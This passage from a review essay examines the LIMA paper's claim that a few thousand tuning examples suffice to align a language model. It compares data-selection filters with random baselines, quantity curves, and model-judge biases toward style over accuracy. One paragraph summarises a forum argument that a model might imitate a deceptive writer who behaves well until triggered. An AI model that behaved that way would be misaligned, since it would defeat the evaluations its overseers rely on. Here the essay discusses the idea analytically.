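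With only 20 prompts, the difference between failure rates of 12% and 20% could easily be chance, but performance clearly did not collapse. This fits the idea that the model was drawing on what it learned from its pre-training data, which probably included plenty of comedy.

### Varying diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues tested which properties of the data mattered by tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Tuning this smaller model was more stable with at least 2,000 examples, so they used that as the minimum. They sampled five responses to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6.

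| 2,000 training examples from | Prompts | Answers | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | Varied | High quality | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | All "how to" questions | High quality | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | Varied | Mixed quality | 3.33 |

The researchers attribute the gap of about a third of a point between the first two rows to prompt diversity. But the wikiHow answers are also more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange ones, and most are formatted as multi-part articles. A model that has learned to answer everything with a long how-to article might get lower grades for that reason alone. A better test would vary the range of prompts within one site, for example by comparing 2,000 questions from a single Stack Exchange community with 2,000 from all of them.

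The half-point gap between filtered and unfiltered answers is easier to interpret because both sets come from the same site. But the filter selects for length and style as well as votes, and the grading instructions also give credit for style. A response worth 5 is insightful but poorly organised, while one worth 6 uses headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The half point is therefore weak evidence that more accurate training answers produce a more accurate model, and it is quite compatible with the hypothesis that tuning teaches format.

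Hand-picking the examples may not be essential either. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned models on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. GPT-4 and PaLM-2, used as judges, consistently preferred these models to ones tuned on LIMA's data.

#### More data from the same source

Zhou and colleagues tested quantity by training the small model on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples. The grades stayed flat, and the researchers conclude that adding examples may not help unless the prompts also become more diverse.

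The curve supports little more than that conclusion, which is narrower than "1,000 examples are enough". All the examples came from one source, so the larger sets only added more of the same kind of question and answer. The selection method also took the highest-scoring questions first, so a set 16 times as large may have included weaker material. A single automatic grader scoring on a six-point scale could also miss a modest improvement.

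A later paper using the same base models, *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), found no such plateau. The team, which includes five of the researchers behind LIMA, began with 3,200 human-written examples. They trained a model to work backwards from a response to a prompt, and used it to write prompts for 502,000 passages of web text. A second model rated the pairs, and the team kept the best 41,821. As they tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on more of these selected pairs, its win rate against DaVinci003 kept rising, but adding unselected pairs did not help.

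Both the small model and the 65-billion-parameter model were still improving at 40,000 examples. The table compares assistants built on LLaMA 65B by their win rates against DaVinci003, with GPT-4 as judge. Humpback is Li and colleagues' model, and Guanaco is another team's model, tuned on human-written conversations.

| Model | Tuning examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 62.7% |
| Guanaco | 9,000 | 71.8% |
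| Humpback | 45,000 | 83.7% |

The three models differ in the source of their data as well as the amount, so the increase down the table is not a pure effect of quantity. To compare sources, Li and colleagues fitted the small model's win rate *w* to the formula

*w* = α log *N* + *C*,

where *N* is the number of examples and α is the gain from each fixed multiple of *N*. They got an α of 6.95 for Humpback's data, 2.86 for LIMA's and 0.22 for the Flan collection. How much a model gains from more data evidently depends on what the data contain, and LIMA's flat curve describes one source. The few-examples claim survives in a weak form, since 1,000 examples do produce a usable assistant. The strong form, in which a small set exhausts what tuning can do, does not fit these results.

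### Stack Exchange text in LLaMA's pre-training

LLaMA was pre-trained on a great deal of Stack Exchange text before Zhou and colleagues tuned it. Touvron and colleagues list Stack Exchange as 2% of the pre-training mixture, which comes to about 28 billion tokens for the largest model. LIMA's 400 Stack Exchange examples contain roughly 260,000 tokens. Touvron and colleagues kept the 28 largest sites and sorted the answers to each question from highest score to lowest. The pre-training data therefore included a vast number of questions followed directly by their best-rated answer, the pattern that LIMA's Stack Exchange examples teach.

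LLaMA had probably seen some of the same Stack Exchange question-and-answer pairs during pretraining, since both teams favoured high-scoring answers. LIMA also draws on smaller Stack Exchange sites, wikiHow and Reddit, which Touvron and colleagues do not list as separate sources. But general web pages make up 82% of LLaMA's pretraining mixture and may well include text from all three.

This overlap is consistent with the hypothesis, but it limits what LIMA can show. The experiment shows that a few hundred examples are enough to bring out a format the model has encountered many times, but not how many it would take to teach an unfamiliar one.

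The overlap also offers another explanation for the flat quantity curve. If the model had already trained on most of the 32,000 question-and-answer pairs, it had little left to learn from them except when to answer that way. The curve might have risen if the material had been new to the model.

### Thirty dialogues and six format examples

None of the 1,000 examples contains more than one exchange, so Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA in ten live conversations. It often referred back sensibly to earlier messages, but in six of the ten it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. In one conversation, LIMA answered that it would use a time machine to watch the 1969 Moon landing. When the user asked for a fictional essay based on that answer, LIMA mostly repeated it. In a later attempt, it had Buzz Aldrin step onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong, although its first answer had correctly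 put Armstrong first.

The researchers then collected 30 dialogues, writing 10 themselves and adapting 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange. They tuned a fresh copy of the base model on all 1,030 examples and held 10 new conversations starting with the same prompts.

| | Without dialogues | With 30 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent responses | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Failed responses | 15 of 42 | 1 of 46 |

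The new version was significantly better in seven conversations and tied in three. Zhou and colleagues see this as support for the view that the ability came from pre-training and needed only a little supervision to bring it out. This is some of the paper's better evidence, because the base model and the other 1,000 examples stayed the same. Thirty dialogues seem unlikely to teach a model to keep track of a conversation from scratch, and the first version could already do so some of the time.

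The sample is small, though. Failures within one conversation are probably related, so the 42 responses from ten conversations carry less information than 42 independent responses would. The users also had to adapt their later messages to each model's replies, so the two versions did not receive identical prompts.

The appendix describes an even smaller change. In early trials, LIMA answered many questions well but was unreliable when a prompt specified the structure of the answer. The researchers added six examples with such requirements, including a product page with set headings, and report a great improvement on a few test questions. One question asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan and listed the parts it had to include. Without the six examples, the model ignored the list and wrote an executive summary for an invented business. With them, it worked through the required parts in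 order, even though the training data contained no marketing plans.

Zhou and colleagues give no scores for this test, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. It supports the idea that a handful of examples can elicit a skill, but 994 good examples had failed to elicit it, so 1,000 looks less like a natural threshold. The number of examples an assistant needs may depend on how many separate habits its developers want, with a few examples for each. The researchers knew which examples to add because they had looked at the model's mistakes on their development prompts.

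### "Less is less for alignment"

A post on an AI-safety research forum, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, calls the LIMA paper "straightforwardly misleading", partly over its treatment of ties. Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract that LIMA's responses were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. LIMA won only 18% of the comparisons. In the other 25%, the judge thought neither response was significantly better, which is a looser standard than "equivalent".

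The post estimates what would have happened if the judges had been forced to choose. It treats a judge's preference for LIMA as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and, to keep the units simple, a standard deviation of 1. The judge names a winner only when the preference is strong enough in one direction. If the threshold is the same in both directions, then

μ = ½ [Φ⁻¹(share of wins) − Φ⁻¹(share of losses)],

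where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and LIMA's share without ties is Φ(μ). Against GPT-4, μ is ½ (−0.92 − 0.18), or −0.55, which gives LIMA 29%. The corresponding figures are 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca.

This doesn't change which models beat LIMA, but it makes "competitive with GPT-4" sound generous. One commenter replied that GPT-4 was the best model available, so even coming close to it with so little tuning was an achievement.

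#### The missing benchmarks

The post also objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, such as MMLU for general knowledge, and tested their safety prompts only on LIMA. Commenters disagreed about how much the benchmarks would have added. One thought human judgement was better than most benchmarks, partly because test questions leak into training data. Another pointed out that MMLU measures capability, which alignment training is very unlikely to improve.

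The second reply is a good reason to run the test. If tuning adds no knowledge, LIMA and its base model should get about the same MMLU score once both can follow the format, and a clear difference would count against the hypothesis. Other kinds of tuning on LLaMA 65B have given mixed evidence. Li and colleagues raised its score from 54.8 to 59.0 with no examples in the prompt, but the untuned model scores 63.4 with five examples, so their gain looks like elicitation. Touvron and colleagues briefly instruction-tuned the model and got 68.9, also with five examples. Either five examples do not bring out all the base model's knowledge, or this tuning added something useful for the test.

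In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tuned MPT base models, a different family from LIMA's, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They compared models tuned on LIMA's examples with models tuned on two sets of more than 56,000 shorter ones. The models tuned on LIMA's data did better with GPT-4 as judge but worse on a suite of 34 standard benchmarks.

Models tuned on random subsets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the larger sets did about as well on the benchmarks as models tuned on the full sets, though GPT-4 rated the subset-tuned models poorly. Combining 1,000 examples from LIMA with 1,000 from a larger set gave good results on both the benchmarks and GPT-4's ratings. So a small set was enough for either score, as the hypothesis predicts, but its examples had to resemble the test. The critic was right to worry about relying on judges alone, and *Style Outweighs Substance* later reported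 that the preferences of model judges do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

#### Average quality and reliability

The post's last argument is theoretical. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writers, including deceptive ones who behave well until something triggers them. Such a writer could also have produced a small set of good examples, so fine-tuning on those examples cannot rule out bad behaviour later. The critic thinks reinforcement learning could in theory avoid the problem, because it trains the model to do more than predict text.

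This argument applies equally to large tuning sets, since a million well-behaved examples are also consistent with a writer who is waiting for a trigger to misbehave. If it is sound, it counts against supervised fine-tuning in general and does little to settle whether 1,000 examples are enough.

In a comment thread titled *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a reader objected that the hypothesis never promised to eliminate harmful responses. The critic replied that the criticism was aimed at the corollary that a rather small set of examples can "sufficiently tune" a model, but conceded that Zhou and colleagues do not define "sufficiently" and might be satisfied with a model that responds safely 80% of the time.

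Another commenter distinguished between a model that gives good responses 99.7% of the time and one we can be 99.7% confident will never give a harmful response. LIMA's main test, with one response to each of 300 prompts, roughly measures how often the model responds well. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial assistants, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak response.

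## Choosing a subset: quality filters and random baselines

Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's examples largely by hand. Other teams soon automated the choice by scoring every example in an existing instruction set and tuning a model on the best few thousand. Such a model often beats one tuned on the whole set, which looks like strong support for the claim that a few examples are enough. But the winning subset differs from the whole set in two ways: it is smaller, and a person or a program has chosen its contents. Tuning on a random subset of the same size tells these apart. If *F* is the score with the full set, *R* with a random subset and *S* with the chosen subset, then

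*S* − *F* = (*R* − *F*) + (*S* − *R*).

*R* − *F* is the effect of using less data, and *S* − *R* is the effect of choosing which data to keep. Using less data helps by itself only if *R* is higher than *F*.

### Four ways to score an example

The simplest way to filter for quality is to have a stronger model rate each example. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) started from the 52,002 examples of the Alpaca dataset, which contains wrong answers, empty responses and requests for images, which a text model cannot draw. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5, and they kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They tuned LLaMA on these with Alpaca's training script. With GPT-4 as judge, the new model beat the original Alpaca on all four test sets, which had 730 prompts in total. When people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on a smaller set of prompts,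 the new model won on 63, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, took the superficial alignment hypothesis as their starting point. If tuning only steers a model towards a way of responding, then good tuning data are data that steer it well. They measured this by the tuned model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts GPT-4's answers to a set of test prompts. To avoid tuning a model for every candidate subset, they learned to predict the loss. They mixed 129 sets of 1,000 examples from four sources, tuned Llama 2 7B on each, and fitted the rule

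log *L* = *c* − 0.0078 *Rew* + 0.4421 *Und* − 0.3212 *Nat* − 0.1520 *Coh*,

where *L* is the loss and *c* a constant. *Rew* is the score from a reward model, which rates responses, and the other terms are automatic ratings of how understandable, natural and coherent a response is. Oddly, more understandable responses predict a worse model. The team applied the rule to 100,000 examples from OpenOrca, a set of responses by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and searched for the subset size with the lowest loss. It was 2,532.

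Zhao and colleagues selected the 1,000 examples with the longest responses, which requires no model. ChatGPT gave most of those from Alpaca a score of 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have rejected them. The two filters therefore chose almost entirely different examples from Alpaca. Judges preferred the model tuned on either subset to one tuned on the whole dataset, so Alpaca evidently does not contain just one set of good examples.

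Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, introduced Deita, a method that selects examples for difficulty, quality and diversity. They had ChatGPT rewrite 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times each, adding constraints or reasoning steps to make them harder. ChatGPT then scored the six versions side by side, because it gave most examples similar marks when scoring them one at a time. They trained a small LLaMA model to predict these difficulty scores, and trained another on quality scores for responses that ChatGPT had improved step by step. Deita ranks the pool by the product of the two scores and selects from the top down, skipping any example too similar to one already chosen.

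LLaMA 13B tuned on 6,000 examples chosen this way from a pool of about 300,000 scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers to 80 conversational questions from 1 to 10. It scored 5.84 when tuned on 6,000 random examples. Tuning on 3,000 chosen examples was enough to match the full pool.

### Size or choice?

Two of these studies report all three scores in the equation. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models. Chen and colleagues used subsets of about 9,000 Alpaca examples, and Zhao and colleagues used subsets of 1,000 Alpaca examples.

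| Study and test | Full set | Random subset | Chosen subset | Effect of size | Effect of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, MMLU (exam questions) | 40.86 | 36.93 | 38.78 | −3.93 | +1.85 |
| Chen and colleagues, BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 33.01 | 31.89 | 33.76 | −1.12 | +1.87 |
| Chen and colleagues, DROP (reading comprehension) | 25.87 | 25.88 | 26.03 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Chen and colleagues, HumanEval (programming) | 11.69 | 11.59 | 12.20 | −0.10 | +0.61 |
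| Zhao and colleagues, MT-Bench | 3.74 | 3.74 | 3.96 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

Shrinking the set at random never helped noticeably, so the gains came from which examples were chosen. But random shrinking also barely lowered scores on three of the five tests, and this result supports the claim that a few examples are enough. If a random 1,000 examples do as well as 52,000, most of the 52,000 were redundant for that score, regardless of what a filter can add. The exception is MMLU, where the full set remained best for the 13-billion-parameter model too.

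In the MT-Bench row, the comparison with the full set mixes the effect of dataset size with that of the training settings. Zhao and colleagues trained on their 1,000-example sets for 15 passes, with texts of up to 2,048 tokens, but on the full set for three passes, with a limit of 512 tokens.

Cao and colleagues found a small benefit from using fewer examples, even when they were chosen at random. The loss on MT-Bench prompts was 0.763 with 90,000 random examples, 0.746 with 1,000 random ones and 0.711 with the 1,000 that scored best. In a separate check, a model tuned on 1,000 random examples from the GPT-4 half of the pool had a loss of 0.712, so at this size the rule was no better than choosing at random from GPT-4's responses. GPT-4 also wrote the test answers, so the loss favours data that resembles GPT-4's writing. On four question-answering benchmarks, the rule had no advantage over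 random selection. The model tuned on 10,000 chosen examples averaged 58.65, the one tuned on 10,000 random examples averaged 58.74, and the untuned model averaged 54.32.

#### Were the discarded examples bad?

Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments on the effect of selecting examples. In the first, they drew random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 from their 9,229 good examples. The full set did best on all four test sets, and about 6,000 examples were needed to match the original Alpaca, so adding more good examples helped. In the second, they lowered the quality threshold to 4.0, which let in roughly 30,000 more examples. The resulting model did worse than AlpaGasus and beat the original Alpaca on only two of the four test sets. Together, these results suggest that training on less data improved Alpaca because much of the discarded data was poor.

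Drawing random subsets from a fixed filtered set is a better way to vary the size than moving down a ranked list, because it keeps the average quality the same. Liu and colleagues found that Deita's performance rose and then fell as they chose more examples, and they conclude that even a strong pool contains a limited amount of good data. But each step down the list adds examples with lower scores, so quality and quantity change together along their curve.

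If filters work mainly by removing bad data, they should help most with bad pools. Liu and colleagues tested this with a weaker pool of 100,000 examples, about half of them from Alpaca. Choosing 6,000 examples by quality score alone, rather than at random, raised the MT-Bench score by 0.74 in the weaker pool and by 0.35 in the stronger one. But random examples from the stronger pool (5.84) still beat the best selection from the weaker pool (5.67). *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) also reports the largest gains on noisy data, where 10,000 chosen examples beat the full pool by 4.89 points for a Llama 3 model and 3.29 for a Qwen2.5 model. But both models had already been through post-training, so this result is weak evidence about how much tuning a base model needs.

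Response length fits the pattern less neatly. With PaLM-2 as judge, models tuned on the 1,000 longest examples beat models tuned on a random 1,000.

| Pool | Longest wins | Tie | Random wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 72.1% | 18.0% | 9.9% |
| Evol-Instruct, 70,000 examples | 39.7% | 29.1% | 31.2% |
| OpenHermes, about 1 million examples | 84.3% | 10.4% | 5.3% |

Zhao and colleagues regard Evol-Instruct as better data than Alpaca, so we would expect the smaller gain there. But the gain is largest on OpenHermes, which has a good reputation, so choosing long responses probably teaches the model a fuller style as well as excluding poor examples.

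### How much a filter adds from outside

A small filtered set can depend on a great deal of outside judgement. AlpaGasus was selected using ChatGPT's ratings of all 52,002 Alpaca examples, and LIMA drew on the votes of Stack Exchange users as well as its makers' own reading. The few-examples claim is about the number of examples, which doesn't measure this judgement.

Zhao and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo to criticise each of their 1,000 longest Alpaca responses and write a better one, which added outside help without changing the number of examples. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts with an automatic judge.

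| Tuning data | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.74% | 3.42% |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16% | 7.13% |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten | 6.00% | 11.74% |

For both models, rewriting the responses helped more than choosing them had. GPT-3.5-Turbo was prompted to keep the content and improve qualities such as detail and structure, so the gain fits the claim that tuning teaches style. It fits less well with the idea that the number of examples measures how much a model has been taught, since the same 1,000 prompts produced quite different assistants.

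Filtering by a strong model's judgement does not always help, though. When Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT score examples directly, much as Chen and colleagues did, the 6,000 chosen examples did worse than 6,000 random ones in both pools (5.61 against 5.84, and 4.44 against 4.93). To save money, they scored only 50,000 examples from each pool. Still, a filter that beats random selection in one study can do worse than random selection in another with different data and a different test.

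### Random selection from large pools

A single random subset is an unreliable baseline. Liu and colleagues report a score of 4.93 for random selection from their weaker pool in two comparisons and 4.34 in another, a gap almost as large as their filter's gain. The set-ups may have differed, but random subsets can also score differently by chance.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, therefore made five random draws for each comparison. They drew 10,000 examples at a time from two pools, OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and the English part of WildChat, which has over 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They compared these draws with six methods that score examples without using a stronger model. These include IFD, which compares how well a model predicts a response with and without the instruction, and ZIP, which favours data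 that are hard to compress. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and following instructions.

| Model and pool | Untuned | Full pool | Five random draws | Six methods | Longest in each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | 52.9 | 59.7 | 57.0–59.3 | 54.0–59.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 43.2 | 57.2 | 51.6–54.0 | 47.6–53.5 | 56.2 |
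| Qwen2 7B, WildChat | 52.9 | 61.7 | 58.5–59.6 | 53.8–60.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 43.2 | 54.6 | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2–54.6 | 55.5 |

No method consistently beat random selection, and several scored below the worst random draw. Xia and colleagues also report that none of the differences from random selection was statistically significant. The ranges in the table are better evidence than their test, which is weak because it seems to pool scores from benchmarks whose usual levels are tens of points apart. Pooling them would hide a gain of a point or two.

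The full pool matched or beat all six methods in every row, the reverse of the AlpaGasus result. The simplest explanation is that these pools contain less harmful material than Alpaca. Much of the gap for Llama 3 on OpenHermes comes from grade-school mathematics, where the base model scored 55, the random subsets gave 54 to 60, and the full pool gave 73. Qwen2 started at 72 and did slightly better with 10,000 random examples (82 to 83) than with the full pool (80). So 10,000 examples were enough only for the model that was already good at these problems.

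Xia and colleagues attribute the poor results to a loss of diversity. Ranking by a single score tends to pick similar examples, while random selection keeps the pool's variety. When they grouped OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each, the worst method improved by five points on Llama 3 and three on Qwen2, but this only brought it up to about the level of random selection. Choosing long examples from each cluster did better for Llama 3, but not for Qwen2.

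They left out AlpaGasus and Deita because scoring a million examples with a strong model would cost too much, so their negative result applies to filters that use little outside information.

#### Filters that use the test

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used a still larger pool, the 5.8 million examples in the datasets from which the tuning data for the open model Tülu 2 had been drawn. They tuned Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores over seven tests. For the two middle columns, they chose a separate set of 10,000 examples for each test, and for the last column, they chose one set for all seven.

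| Method | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Responses the base model predicts worst | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Similarity to test-like examples (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similarity to test-like examples (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
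| Similarity to test-like examples (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Many methods did worse than random selection, and some got worse when they had more data to choose from. A filter biased towards odd examples can find more of them in a larger pool. RDS+ clearly performed best. It represents each example by the internal activations of the model to be tuned and picks those closest to a few dozen or a few hundred sample questions from the target test, so it has direct information about that test. On grade-school mathematics, 10,000 examples chosen by RDS+ from the large pool gave a score of 33.9, about twice that of random examples. On MMLU they gave 47.5, compared with 46.9 for random examples, so even well-targeted selection barely improved the score on this test of knowledge.

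To see how much RDS+ depends on such samples, Ivison and colleagues replaced them with prompts from Arena Hard, a chat benchmark outside the seven tests. The average fell slightly, from 50.9 to 50.4. But in a second experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 examples from a newer pool, RDS+ scored 76.1 with the original samples and 67.3 with the Arena Hard prompts, while balanced random selection scored 74.7.

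Llama 2 scored 50.8 when tuned on all 5.8 million examples. Tuning it on a random 326,000, balanced across sources, lowered the score by 3.3 points. Choosing the 326,000 with RDS+ scored 3.4 points higher than the random subset, matching the full pool with 6% of the data. That subset is still large, though, and RDS+ outscored the full pool only when it selected more than a million examples.

Selection also requires computing of its own. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, the extra computing for RDS+ was worthwhile only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, report that choosing a subset often takes more resources than tuning on the full dataset. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, found that no method was best in every setting. Methods that compare how examples would change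 the model's parameters often did best on average with small budgets, but their advantage shrank as the budget grew. Nayak and colleagues also criticize many studies for leaving out the untuned model, which is needed to measure how much tuning on any subset improved the model.

### Choosing examples also means choosing sources

The first study in the Tülu series, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), compared 12 whole instruction datasets, some written by people and some by other models. The researchers used them to tune models of 6.7 to 65 billion parameters, then tested knowledge, reasoning, programming, other languages, safety and open-ended requests. Different datasets improved different skills, and no dataset or mixture was best for all of them. The paper says the data can "uncover or enhance specific skills", which leaves open whether tuning brought out those skills or taught them.

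A filter that favours one source will inherit that source's strengths and weaknesses, so the subset it selects can be called "higher quality" only for a given test. In Ivison and colleagues' smaller pool, IFD scored 45.9 on the chat test AlpacaEval, compared with 33.2 for balanced random selection. On SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase from a passage, IFD scored 57.9 and balanced random selection scored 80.6. Ivison and colleagues attribute these results to the kinds of data that IFD tends to select. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) likewise reports that IFD beats Deita on a chat test and loses to it on BBH, although 10% subsets beat the full data on nearly all of that paper's evaluations.

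### Controls that separate the explanations

A small chosen set can beat a large one for several reasons, and each needs its own comparison.

| Possible reason for the gain | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| A smaller set is better in itself | The full set against several random subsets |
| A few good examples are enough | Random subsets of different sizes, all from the filtered data |
| The rejected examples do harm | The filtered data with and without the rejected examples |
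| The filter favours a better source | A random subset with the same mix of sources |
| The filter favours long responses | A random subset with the same response lengths |
| The filter has information about the test | The same filter, tested on tasks unlike its sample questions |

The number of updates matters in all of these comparisons. Chen and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of passes, so the original Alpaca model had more than five times as many updates as AlpaGasus. Training on the full set for only as many updates as the subset would show whether the original model performed worse because of the extra examples or the extra training.

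## How the choice of score changes the verdict

In Ivison and colleagues' runs, the IFD filter looked good on a chat test and bad on a reading test. Similarly, the same tuned model can count for or against the superficial alignment hypothesis, depending on how researchers score its answers.

### The same models, scored twice

Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of the base model Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task. The tasks were GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, and SubQA, which consists of multi-hop questions, where a model needs one fact to find the next. For instance, to say which government position the star of the film *Kiss and Tell* held, a model must first identify her as Shirley Temple.

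They counted the correct answers. They also showed GPT-4o both models' responses to each question, gave it the instructions that Zhou and colleagues had given their judges, and asked which response was better.

| Test and score | Tuned on LIMA's data | Tuned on the task | Neither better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% | |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o's choice | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
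| SubQA, correct answers | 21% | 36% | |
| SubQA, GPT-4o's choice | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the LIMA-tuned model answered 14.7% of the questions correctly and the task-tuned model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model's response on 84.4% of the questions, which was almost every comparison that had a winner. The task-tuned model was right where the LIMA-tuned model was wrong on at least 46.5 − 14.7 = 31.8% of the questions. If both scores used the same responses, GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 31.8 + 84.4 − 100 = 16.2% of the questions, or about one in six.

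Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that model judges can favour chatbot-style answers even when the mathematics is poor. The GSM8K training responses end with a bare number after a row of hash marks. The SubQA responses read more like ordinary help, with a line announcing a step-by-step answer and a closing sentence that states it. This may be why preference and accuracy agree on SubQA, though two tasks are too few to be sure. GPT-4o also graded accuracy on SubQA, but it was given the correct answer for that task.

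The accuracy scores on GSM8K show that a different 1,000 examples would have prepared the model for mathematics much better than the 1,000 general ones did. The preferences alone would suggest that the general examples had worked well. Both sets are small, so this comparison is about the kind of example and does not refute the claim that a few are enough.

### A worked example of weighting

An overall score combines several qualities, and their weights affect how the score changes as the tuning set grows. In an invented case, a team increases its tuning set from 100 examples to 10,000. The share of answers in the right format rises from 95% to 97%, and the share with the right result rises from 35% to 62%.

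| Weight on format and accuracy | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 89.0 | 93.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% and 90% | 41.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 |

The curve looks saturated when most of the weight is on format, but the same models seem to be learning a great deal when accuracy gets most of the weight. If *w* is the weight on format, the score rises by 2*w* + 27(1 − *w*) points, so each extra tenth of weight on format reduces the rise by 2.5 points.

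The format-heavy score also starts high, at 89. An early, high plateau normally suggests that the base model already had the ability, but here the model with 100 examples gets almost two-thirds of its results wrong. The test might not detect the 4.5-point rise, because the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points if the totals were pass rates on 300 prompts, the number in LIMA's main test.

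The invented numbers follow a pattern that Raghavendra and colleagues found when they sorted their models' mistakes. Formatting had largely stopped improving after 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving.

### What judges reward

Nobody sets how much each quality counts toward a judge's overall preference, so researchers have to infer it. *Style Outweighs Substance* had four model judges rate responses on five qualities and also give an overall verdict. Across the tested models, the correlation with the verdict was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

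A correlation between a trait and the score does not show how much that trait counts toward the score, because a better model may improve in several ways at once. The researchers therefore also edited the responses of one highly rated model and measured how much its score fell.

| Change to every response | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
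| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The sarcasm edit is larger, since it affects the whole response and the error affects only one fact. Even so, a judge that deducts so little for an important error is a poor way to test whether tuning has taught a model anything true.

The same paper compares tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on benchmarks with known answers and on Arena-Hard, where a model judges their responses against GPT-4's. The model in the last row was tuned on the Magpie data plus 60,000 preference pairs.

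| Tuning data | Knowledge | Following instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix, 330,000 examples | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Magpie, 450,000 examples | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie with preference pairs | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

The Tulu model beat both Magpie models on all three benchmark scores, but the judge ranked it far below them. Adding preference pairs more than doubled Magpie's Arena-Hard score while its knowledge score fell.

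The researchers also plotted all four scores against the size of the supervised tuning set. The three benchmark scores rose with size, instruction following the most, but the Arena-Hard score did not. They present these results as evidence against Zhou and colleagues' conclusion about quantity. However, the larger sets also came from different sources, so the curves do not isolate the effect of size.

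Human judges might not resolve the disagreement between scores either, because their preferences seem to have much in common with those of Arena-Hard's LLM judge. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.81 with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote, but only 0.40 and 0.51 with two large benchmark suites.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Human raters were just as easy to impress in an earlier study of models that copy another model's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on ChatGPT's responses, taken mainly from conversations users had posted online. They varied the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The largest set was about 200 times the size of LIMA's.

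About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' responses to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation responses as equal or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the tuned models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, however much imitation data the researchers added.

The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31. The targeted data were 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test.

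| Model | Untuned | Broad conversations | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

For the larger model, broad imitation widened the gap to ChatGPT from 11 points to 16, while the targeted data cut it to 4. Format may explain some of this. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to chat can give the correct answer in the wrong format and still fail. The 6,000 targeted questions may also have taught the model some facts.

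To explain the raters' enthusiasm, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the responses resembled ChatGPT's.

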